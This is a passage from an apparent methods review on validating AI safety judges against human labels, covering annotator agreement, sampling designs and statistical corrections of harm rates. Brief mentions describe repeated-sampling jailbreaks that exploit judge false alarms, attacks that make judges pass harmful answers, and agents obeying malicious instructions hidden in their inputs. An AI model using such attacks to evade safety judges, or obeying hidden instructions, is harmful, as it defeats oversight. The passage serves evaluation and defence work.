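The averages could also mislead when Welbl and colleagues compared groups. With the most strictly filtered model, Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human toxicity ratings averaged 0.02 and 0.04 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors about as large as those averages. The human ratings did not show the gap in Perspective's results.

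Attacks on models can exploit a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it. One method that Schwinn and colleagues tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

after n harmless answers. That is 0.1% for one answer, 9.5% for 100 and practically 100% for 10,000. A judge with 99.9% specificity would be excellent for scoring single answers and useless for this purpose.

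In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate by the judge's labels but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. The correction is rough, since a request with several flagged answers is more likely to include a real success. If 22% of flags are correct and the mistakes are independent, five flagged answers have a 71% chance of including at least one that is harmful. The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request, though this would help less than the calculation suggests if the judge repeats its mistakes on the same request.

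Deliberate attacks on judges are a further danger, and Eiras and colleagues found that some could make a judge pass every harmful answer.

### Newer judges on different tasks

A judge's agreement with people can vary greatly from one task to another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 200 chatbot answers. GPT-4o mini agreed with the human labels on 93% of the answers and caught 99 of the 112 unsafe ones, with a kappa of about 0.86. *INFUSE* (2026) tested whether AI agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. There, GPT-4o mini caught only 60% of the cases that people identified, and its kappa was 0.53.

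The *INFUSE* sample probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it included extra items on which judges disagreed. But a committee of judges reached a kappa of 0.92 on the same items, so it was possible to label them. A team that relied on GPT-4o mini's good result with chatbots would have underestimated how often agents were compromised.

Using a newer model doesn't guarantee better agreement. On the 200 chatbot answers, Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human labels 82.0% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 84.5% for Llama Guard 2. The main experiments used the same instructions with GPT-4o mini throughout, which may have favoured that judge. It is hard to tell whether Sonnet 5 was less accurate or applied a different standard without knowing which answers it labelled differently.

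*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, found more consistent results. It compared judges with human labels on answers from five models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had kappas between 0.70 and 0.73, but Claude Opus 4.5 covered only 77.4% of the items, compared with more than 98% for the other two. If a judge leaves out the most dangerous answers, its agreement on the rest won't represent the whole benchmark.

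Strong judges can also agree closely in a less common language. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of Bengali, used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score 15,822 answers. The judges' kappa was 0.79, and the attack success rates they measured correlated at 0.99 across models. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one judge, but both judges could still misunderstand Bengali in the same way.

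### Whether errors differ between the things compared

When comparing conditions, a constant error rate is often less damaging than one that changes between them. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) measured how well a judge agreed with a person on four versions of an image-based attack. The person labelled 250 of the results, and the judge's kappa with those labels ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 depending on the version.

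Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have raised one version's estimated success rate by 7.2 percentage points and lowered another's by 3.4, changing the gap between them by 10.6 points. None of the study's main rankings reversed, so its conclusions held, but a change that large might reverse the rankings in a study with smaller differences.

A judge's agreement with humans sometimes carries over well. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to judge answers to the same requests in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. On 185 answers, Claude's kappa with a human annotator was 0.86 for unsafe compliance, and the paper reports that reliability was stable across the three forms. That supports the paper's comparison between languages, although 55 answers in Chinese and 55 in mixed language are too few to reveal a modest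 difference in reliability.

Spreading a limited number of labels over many conditions helps to find large failures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) collected 859 human-labelled answers from 12 systems and 10 attacks, about seven for each combination. That is enough to notice a judge that fails on an entire system or attack, but not to measure its accuracy on a particular combination. The answers also came from only 15 original requests, so they offer little evidence about new topics. The team used these answers to choose its judges, so agreement on them is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new ones.

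## Human labels as the reference and how far people agree

Most of the checks that have reached the strongest conclusions so far treated human labels as correct. People are usually a better reference than an older classifier because categories such as hate and graphic violence rest on human judgment, and people's mistakes are less likely to match a judge's. People can also apply a new definition once someone explains it, which Q16 cannot do. But people get tired, misread instructions and disagree about what counts as harmful, so their labels contain errors too.

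### How a human audit is run

In a human audit, people label a sample of the items the judge has labelled, and researchers compare the two sets of labels. The result depends on who the labellers are, what definition they use, what they can see and how the researchers combine their answers.

Some teams label the items themselves, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for their images from commercial generators. These teams know the subject well, but their labels may reflect the same assumptions they wrote into the judge's prompt. Other teams hire professionals. For *Judge's Verdict*, a study of judges that grade factual answers, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) put their annotators through a 350-task pilot and required 80% accuracy before the real work began.

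The labellers and the judge should work from the same definition. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave their labellers three options (no or weak violation, borderline, explicit violation) without a detailed rubric or examples, while the judge had detailed criteria. When the two disagreed, they may have been applying different definitions. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave people the same rubric as the judge. That makes the comparison fairer, although both will miss any harm that the rubric leaves out.

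Labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because they may accept it when they are unsure. The annotators for *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counsellors, worked independently and without knowing the judge's predictions. Ideally, labellers also shouldn't know which system produced an output, since they may expect a model with added defences to be safer.

Researchers have to turn several labels for each item into one. They can take a majority vote, drop the items on which people disagree, or ask the labellers to settle their differences by discussion, as Leng and colleagues did. Discussion hides the original disagreement, so researchers need to record the independent labels first.

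### How far people agree about harm

The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains 1,340 chatbot conversations with more than 2.5 million safety ratings from large and deliberately diverse groups of raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on the DICES-350 subset and found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.20. Other studies of text found more agreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people label borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified, and *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) had two people label chatbots' answers to prompts.

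| Material | Study | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations, diverse raters | Omar and colleagues | 0.20 |
| Borderline prompts | *Paved with True Intents* | 0.55 |
| Chatbot answers | *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | 0.66 |
| Flattery, false intimacy and similar behaviour by chatbots | Huang and colleagues | 0.73 and 0.76 |
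| Images, nudity | Kharlapenko and colleagues | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| Images, self-injury | Kharlapenko and colleagues | 0.38 |
| Images, graphic violence | Kharlapenko and colleagues | 0.37 |
| Images, suicide | Kharlapenko and colleagues | 0.34 |
| Images, hate | Kharlapenko and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Images, five kinds of unsafe content | Leng and colleagues | 0.79 |

These measures all correct for chance, but they are different statistics and depend on prevalence, so small differences between rows mean little. Large differences need an explanation. In Leng and colleagues' study, two annotators with postgraduate degrees and experience of judging unsafe images chose between safe and unsafe. For every category except nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues had three people choose among three labels for 433 images from DALL·E 3, which blocks much of the obvious harm. The low figure for hate therefore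 shows only that these three people, with little guidance, often disagreed about these images, not that people can't agree about hateful images.

The three-way scale also makes that figure hard to apply to the judge's scores, for which only explicit violations counted as harmful. If one person chose "no or weak violation" and another chose "borderline", their disagreement lowered the kappa even though both labels counted as harmless.

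Difficult items reduce agreement even when people have a written rule. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark labeled by language models, gave people the relevant safety rule with each item. Their individual verdicts matched the benchmark's label on 88.1% of the original requests but only 72.6% of the responses, which were deliberately placed near the boundary of the rule.

### Careless mistakes and real disagreement

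Two people may label the same item differently because one of them made a mistake or because they have different views about what is harmful. More labels and better training help with mistakes. When people really disagree, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of how many hold each view. The *DICES Dataset* paper acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to separate sincerely held beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

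If disagreement is random, averaging reduces it quickly. When single ratings correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of n people correlate at

nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With an r of 0.20, the reliability of the average rating is 0.43 for panels of three, 0.71 for panels of ten and 0.96 for panels of a hundred. A very large panel can therefore give stable ratings even when individuals barely agree. But the ratings would be just as stable if they reflected the largest group's views and a minority consistently disagreed.

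Most of the disagreement between the two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* probably came from different thresholds for flagging an answer. The paper's counts and agreement rates imply that they labelled 1,050 answers. Human 1 flagged 161 and Human 2 flagged 103. They disagreed on 78 answers, and Human 1 alone flagged 68 of those. Random slips by two equally careful people would be divided more evenly.

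The judge, a Gemini model, flagged 163 answers, and its apparent accuracy depends heavily on which person is the reference.

| Reference | Share of answers flagged by the reference | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 15.3% | 86% | 85% |
| Human 2 | 9.8% | 91% | 58% |

A team that had hired only Human 2 would have concluded that two in five of the judge's flags were false alarms.

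Some disagreement is clearly error. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people's labels of HarmBench conversations with those of three language models given detailed written definitions. The models were unanimous more often than the people in all three categories of harm tested. The paper then examined all 91 cases in which the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about the user's intent, and found two systematic mistakes by the annotators.

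That is a reason to train annotators better, but the models' unanimity doesn't show that they were right, since language models share many mistakes. Models also don't always agree about safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items sampled from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and that even models from the same family disagreed.

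Labels with only moderate agreement can still be useful. In *Paved with True Intents*, kappa between people was 0.55, yet replacing a dataset's original labels with the new human ones raised the average F1 score of classifiers trained on it from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, but it suggests that the human labels were more informative than the originals.

### Majority votes and discarded items

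Majority voting removes many random mistakes. If three people each label 85% of items correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is correct on 94%. A perfect judge would appear 85% accurate against one person's labels and 94% accurate against the majority's.

Voting works less well when people really disagree. Suppose 40% of all possible labellers would call an image harmful. A majority vote among three of them would still call it harmful 35% of the time, so the judge's score on that image depends partly on which three people the team hired.

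Some teams discard the items on which people disagree. This removes unreliable labels, but it also removes the hardest items. For example, if three people label 1,000 outputs and all agree on 800, such a team would discard the other 200.

| | Outputs | Judge matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 800 | 760 (95%) |
| People split two to one | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 880 (88%) |

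The same judge is 88% accurate if the team keeps every output and 95% accurate if it discards those on which the labelers split. The higher figure is correct for clear cases but misleading when the team applies the judge to a benchmark in which a fifth of the outputs are contested.

Excluding items on which experts disagree usually raises a judge's measured agreement with human labels, but not always. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on a task outside safety, classifying how chatbots respond when users challenge them. For three aspects of the responses, the judge matched one expert on 80% to 91% of labels, and on 84% to 96% where two experts agreed. For a fourth aspect, whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim, it matched the expert on 71% of the full sample but only 45% of the responses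 on which both experts agreed.

*MHSafeEval* compared the judge with each annotator separately, leaving out replies that the annotator had rated neutral. The judge matched Annotator A on 86.8% of the remaining replies (kappa 0.33) and Annotator B on 80.0% (kappa 0.39). The paper calls this strong alignment, mainly because the judge caught more than 90% of the replies that people considered harmful.

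The published rates imply that Annotator A considered only 9 of 91 replies harmless and that the judge flagged 5 of those 9 as harmful. Annotator B considered 23 of 90 harmless, and the judge flagged 14 of them. A judge that flagged every reply would have matched Annotator A on 90%, slightly more than the real judge. The exclusions probably also removed some borderline replies, which would have been the best test of the judge's specificity.

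### Comparing the judge with another person

If people often disagree with each other, it is unfair to expect a judge to match them perfectly. Many researchers therefore compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. In the example with 1,000 outputs, two people agree on all 800 clear outputs and, on average, a third of the split ones, so they agree 86.7% of the time. The judge also agrees with a single person 86.7% of the time, so by this standard it is as good as another labeller.

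In *EUDAIMONIA*, the AI judge agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other. The benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Six people, working in three pairs, labelled 90 answers, so each answer had two human labels. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while the people in each pair agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

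The difference is small, but the sample is also small. The kappa between people has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.14, so the judge could be as consistent as a person or noticeably worse. Huang and colleagues then ran a larger study with 180 new answers, 20 for each of nine rules. Kappa was 0.65 between the judge and people and 0.73 between people, though the gap was much larger for some rules.

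| Behaviour that the rule prohibits | Agreement between two people | Agreement between judge and person |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal information | 95% | 97.5% |
| Imitating human speech | 75% | 82.5% |
| Hooks to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% |
| Flattery | 90% | 70% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% |

Each human figure for a single rule is based on only 20 pairs of labels, so most of these gaps are uncertain. The gap for flattery is the most convincing, because two other judges also agreed with people only 65% of the time. A team could reasonably use Opus for the overall score but treat its flattery results with caution.

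Huang and colleagues had also revised the rubric until Opus's verdicts matched their own reading of the rules, which could have favoured Opus. They did not tune the rubric to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it still reached a kappa of 0.72 with people on the original 90 answers. Tuning therefore probably doesn't explain the good result there, although GPT-5.4 reached only 0.60.

Han and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a pass mark. They take the judge's average kappa with people, subtract the average kappa between people, and divide by the standard deviation of the kappas between people. A judge within one standard deviation of the human average counts as human-like. Of 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those reached or exceeded the human-like range.

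This rule's weakness is that three people form only three pairs, too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If their kappas were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with a kappa of 0.70 would be 12 standard deviations below their average. If they were 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, the same judge would be only 0.6 standard deviations below and would pass.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human labeller. It requires at least three people, and they recommend 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

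1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
2. The judge wins the item if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person wins if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Test whether the judge's win rate is significantly higher than the person's win rate minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
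4. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

In the example with 1,000 outputs, the judge loses to a typical person on the 40 clear outputs it got wrong. It wins on another 40, where that person disagreed with the other two and the judge matched the majority. All other outputs are ties, so the judge passes comfortably. The test gives the wins and losses equal weight, although failing to flag an answer that everyone recognizes as dangerous may be much worse than taking the minority view on a contested one.

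A useless judge can also pass the standard version when harm is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs are harmful, three people label everything correctly and the judge never flags anything. The judge does worse than each person on only five outputs, which is significantly less than the smallest of the three margins, so it passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for imbalanced labels, which safety researchers should normally use. They also warn that a judge may pass because the people were poor labellers, and ask researchers to report how well the people agreed.

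Omar and colleagues developed a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. The permitted drop is

0.1 × (1 − alpha between people).

Because alpha corrects for chance, the judge in the same example that never flags anything would fail this test. Omar and colleagues tried 18 judges on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. The number rose to 95 when each judge could use the best of up to five prompting methods, but some of the increase may be luck, since each judge had several chances to pass.

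The test could be checked against known answers on one dataset, of pictures of everyday objects. Nine combinations of judge and prompting method were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when items have a correct label.

The test is more lenient when people disagree. On DICES-350, where alpha between people is 0.20, the permitted drop is 0.08. Two of the three pairs of labels on a mixed panel include the judge, so its agreement with individual people could be as low as about 0.08 before the panel's alpha fell below 0.12. In practice, the judge has to do somewhat better because the test allows for sampling error. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha between people is at least 0.2, which DICES-350 barely meets.

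### Biases that all the labellers share

None of these comparisons can detect a mistake that every labeller makes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, but 30 of those are threats disguised as jokes, and every labeller labels them harmless. The labellers agree with each other perfectly. A judge that correctly flags all 100 harmful answers and nothing else agrees with the labellers on 97% of answers. The 30 disguised threats it caught count as false alarms, so its apparent precision is 70%. A judge that misses those 30 threats but makes no other mistakes scores 100% on both measures.

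Calderon and colleagues prove that when items have discrete labels, the judge with the best possible score on their test is the one that always reproduces the majority vote. If the majority is biased, the best-scoring judge has the same bias. Omar and colleagues also state that their test cannot detect errors that the judge and the people share.

Adding people from other backgrounds can expose a bias that only some groups have. On DICES-350, four judges passed when Omar and colleagues drew labels from all raters. When they tested the judges separately against 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters, failures that the pooled test did not reveal. A failure can mean that a judge disagrees with a group or that there wasn't enough evidence to show that it agrees, and a judge that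 faces 13 tests has more chances to fail.

Subject experts can help with other biases. Ordinary labellers may all accept a confident answer about chemistry or medicine that a specialist would recognize as dangerous. But if experts and the public both miss the same problem, adding more human labels will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Labelling only what the judge flagged

If people check only the outputs that the judge flagged, which saves effort when harmful outputs are rare, they can measure the judge's precision but not its sensitivity, because nobody looks for the harm that it missed. Schwinn and colleagues' study of jailbreak judges had a related limitation, since people labelled only answers that another model had flagged.

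Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 outputs. People label 200 of the flagged outputs and consider 160 of them harmful, so precision is 80% and about 400 of the 500 flags are correct. No one labeled the other 9,500 outputs, and any number of them could be harmful, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%.

Now suppose people also label 200 randomly chosen outputs that the judge did not flag.

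| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 500 | 9,500 |
| Outputs that people label | 200 | 200 |
| Outputs that people consider harmful | 160 | 4 |
| Estimated harmful outputs in total | 400 | 190 |

Calculating sensitivity directly from the labelled outputs gives 160 / 164 = 98%. This is far too high, because people checked two in five flagged outputs but only about one in fifty of the others. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this problem in 1983, for medical studies in which doctors confirm the diagnosis of only some patients. Let f be the judge's flag rate, h the share of labelled flagged items that are harmful, and m the share of labelled unflagged items that are harmful. Then

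sensitivity = fh / [fh + (1 − f)m]

specificity = (1 − f)(1 − m) / [(1 − f)(1 − m) + f(1 − h)].

In the example, corrected sensitivity is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.019) = 68%. Specificity rises from an uncorrected 83% to 99%.

The correction assumes that, among items with the same verdict from the judge, harmful and harmless items are equally likely to get a human label. Random sampling within each verdict group ensures this. If the team instead picked unflagged outputs that looked suspicious, m would be too high and the corrected sensitivity too low.

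Kharlapenko and colleagues' smaller checks show how the choice of images to label can affect a published figure. For each set of hate or suicide images from two newer generators, one person labelled 30 images that the judge had scored from 0.5 to 0.6 and 30 that it had scored 0.7 or higher. The team counted scores in the higher band as flags. In one set of hate images, precision and recall were both 63%, which corresponds to 19 explicit images in the higher band and 11 in the lower. This recall figure treats the two bands as equally common and leaves out every harmful image that scored below 0.5. The team corrected its attack success rates using precision, so those rates don't depend on the recall figure.

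Even with random sampling, the corrected sensitivity is uncertain because it depends on so few missed items. With 4 harmful outputs among 200, the 95% interval for m is about 0.5% to 5%, which gives a sensitivity between 46% and 88%.

Labelling mistakes also matter a great deal here. If a person wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, all four apparent misses could be that person's mistakes rather than the judge's. Having three people label each unflagged output and using the majority label would reduce this error rate to about 0.1% if their mistakes were unrelated. The number of apparent misses caused by labelling mistakes would then fall from 190 to about 11.

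## Designing a check that uses both people and the older classifier

People can measure how much harm a judge misses by labeling random samples of both the outputs it flagged and those it didn't. But most of the unflagged outputs they read will be harmless. An older classifier can help them find missed harm with less reading, because that harm is usually more common among the outputs the classifier flags. People can use the classifier's flags to help choose which outputs to read, while still deciding for themselves which are harmful.

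### From the claim to the labels

The team should first write down the claim it wants to support. It needs the judge's error rates on a system to report that system's rate of harmful outputs, and the error rates on every system it wants to rank.

The check should use the kinds of outputs the judge is meant to score. The FDA recommends testing the final version of a device on the kinds of patients it is meant for, and warns that a study of only very healthy and very sick people will make the device look more accurate than it is. For a safety judge, this means running the final prompt on outputs from the systems, attacks and defences in the benchmark, including borderline outputs.

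If the benchmark covers several systems, each needs its own share of the labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked its judges on 15 answers from each of nine models, so that no single model dominated the sample. Fifteen answers per model are enough to detect a gross failure, but not much more. If a judge is right on 12 of the 15, its true accuracy on that model could be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

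Next, the team runs the judge and the classifier on every item and counts the four cells of their table: flagged by both, only by the judge, only by the classifier, and by neither. People then label a random sample from each cell. They can label a larger share of the small cells, as long as the calculation gives each cell its proper weight. Let W be a cell's share of all items, and h the share of its labelled items that people consider harmful. Then

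prevalence = sum of Wh over all four cells

judge's sensitivity = (sum of Wh over the two cells that the judge flags) / prevalence.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used a similar design to check its judges. The team grouped responses partly by the judge's verdict, sampled a fixed number from each group, and hid the verdicts from the raters. It then weighted the results to correct for the unequal sampling.

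Skipping the items that neither instrument flagged can hide harmful ones that both missed, even though these items are numerous and nearly all harmless. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. A hospital trust's records covered 1,309 patients who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer. The first test detected nine of them, and both tests missed the tenth. If doctors had investigated only patients with at least one positive result, they would have found nine cancers and concluded that the two tests together had caught every case.

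Finding no misses in a sample doesn't mean there are none. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, audited equal numbers of attacks that its judges had labelled as successes and failures. Every mistake it found was a false alarm, but the paper warns that the judges may still have missed some successes. If people check 100 unflagged outputs and find no harm, up to about 3% of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful.

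### Why relabelling only the disagreements flatters the judge

Many researchers would instead have people review only the items on which the judge and the classifier disagree, and count every agreement as correct. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Here, the judge would be the new test and the classifier the old one. The FDA guidance illustrates the problem with this method using 220 imaginary patients, 51 of whom have the disease.

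| New test | Old test | Patients | Have the disease | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests disagree on nine patients, and the new test is right about eight of them. Discrepant analysis corrects the old test's results for those eight and leaves the other 212 results unchanged. The six patients both tests missed therefore count as healthy.

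| | True value | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| New test's sensitivity | 44 / 51 = 86% | 45 / 46 = 98% |
| New test's specificity | 168 / 169 = 99.4% | 174 / 174 = 100% |

Agreement between the new test and the revised results also rises, from 95.9% to 99.5%. It could not have fallen, because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise agreement. With nine disagreements, it would rise to about 98% on average.

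*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that discrepant analysis usually makes the new test look better than it is. The size of this bias depends on how accurate all the tests involved are and how common the disease is. Relabelling the disagreements shows which instrument is right more often, but not how accurate either one is. The FDA says researchers must also check at least some of the agreements to estimate accuracy without bias.

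The same problem can arise when people are the reference. *DailySafe* (2026) compared the safety verdicts of its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, with human judgments of 300 interactions. The verdicts matched the human judgments on 89.7% of the interactions after the team inspected the disagreements case by case. If the team revised human labels during this inspection, agreement could only have gone up, because the team didn't recheck the labels that already matched.

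The reasons for disagreements are still worth investigating. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, ran further tests on the disputed samples but reported those results separately and calculated the panel's performance from the original results.

### Correcting a flag rate

Once a team knows the judge's sensitivity S and specificity T, it can correct the judge's flag rate f. If a share x of outputs is harmful, the flag rate, as given earlier, is

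f = Sx + (1 − T)(1 − x).

Solving for x gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

x = (f + T − 1) / (S + T − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges, estimating S and T from human-labelled items.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 80%. The corrected rate then depends heavily on its specificity.

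| Specificity | Corrected rate of harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| 98% | 12.8% |
| 95% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 88% | 0% |

If the specificity were below 88%, the estimate would be negative, which would mean that the assumed specificity is wrong for these outputs or that chance has distorted one of the figures. Sensitivity matters much less here. At a specificity of 95%, raising the sensitivity from 70% to 90% only lowers the corrected rate from 10.8% to 8.2%.

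The correction can also raise a flag rate. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags too many outputs when less than 20% are harmful and too few when more than 20% are. Well-defended systems usually fall below that threshold, where false alarms outnumber misses.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to rates based on GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of scientific reviews raised the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. With these error rates, the correction barely changes a raw rate of 20% but lowers a raw rate of 6% to 3.3%. The paper reports the raw and corrected rates side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changes them.

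*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that take audio, compared its safety judge with people on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, but also 43 of the 314 they considered safe. If these error rates held throughout the paper's tests, a reported attack success rate of 20% would really be about 7%. The paper reasonably concludes that its success rates are upper limits. Its other conclusion, that it has if anything underestimated the defence's benefit, holds only if the judge is as prone to false alarms with the defence as without it.

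The sensitivity has to be measured for the same unit as the flag rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge monitoring customer-service conversations, could measure sensitivity only for kinds of failure, not for single replies, so it presents its corrected rates as rough illustrations. It also warns that a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate if the judge misses most failures.

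### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction adds uncertainty because S and T are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − x)²T(1 − T)/m₀ + x²S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S + T − 1)²,

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items in the human-labelled set. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only if people label more items.

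When harm is rare, a precise corrected rate depends mostly on a good estimate of the false alarm rate, so the number of harmless items, m₀, matters a lot. For the judge with a flag rate of 12%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the team's formula recommends nearly four harmless items for every harmful one. A precise estimate of sensitivity, by contrast, requires many harmful items, as an earlier section showed.

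People could also label a random sample of outputs and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than this from the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can label unlimited outputs, both must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are harmful. By their formula, the threshold rises to about 93% when 10% are harmful and 98% when 2% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

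### Why multiplying by precision ignores missed harm

Multiplying the flag rate by the judge's precision is simpler, but it leaves out the harm that the judge misses, as Gao's results for small judges showed. The judge above has a precision of 62%, so this method gives 12% × 0.62 ≈ 7.5%, or Sx, while the true rate is 9.3%.

The error is more serious when a defence changes how visible the harm is. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful with and without a defence, but the defence makes the harm subtler and the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 40%. The judge then correctly flags 4% of all outputs instead of 8%, so the defence appears to have halved the harm.

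*A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged answers because most attacks fail, and labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the same choice in comparing the safety of two models. The team reviewed every answer that its evaluator had labelled unsafe or unknown, skipped those labelled safe because there were too many, and acknowledged that it may have overlooked unsafe answers from both models.

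The team can fix this by checking a modest random sample of the unflagged outputs. If a share m of that sample is harmful, the team adds (1 − f)m to the product.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's flag rate and subtracts the judge's average error on a human-labelled sample. If the judge flags 125 of 1,000 sampled outputs and people label 95 harmful, the judge's rate is three percentage points too high on the sample, so the team subtracts three points from the judge's rate on the remaining outputs. This method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

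A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

x = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate in the sample).

If the sample happens to contain too few outputs that the judge flags, the second term raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

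Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI++ with the best λ is more precise than the basic method, which is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Their formulas give the margins below for a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, when 9.3% of outputs are harmful, people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, and the judge labels those and 9,000 more.

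| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.8 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 points |

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used human labels for a tenth of the comparisons and estimated how often people preferred Claude. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But the 40 to 50 human labels alone would have given intervals at most about 26 points wide. PPI++ avoided the large loss of precision that a weak judge causes with Rogan-Gladen, but these judges' labels added practically nothing to the human ones.

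The Rogan-Gladen estimator's one advantage is that it stays valid when prevalence changes, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference (PPI) became biased when the labelled set and the new outputs had different rates of correct answers. PPI++ therefore suits a team that can label a random sample of the outputs it is reporting on. A team that has to reuse old labels on new outputs needs Rogan-Gladen, and must assume the judge's error rates haven't changed.

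### Why each system needs its own labels

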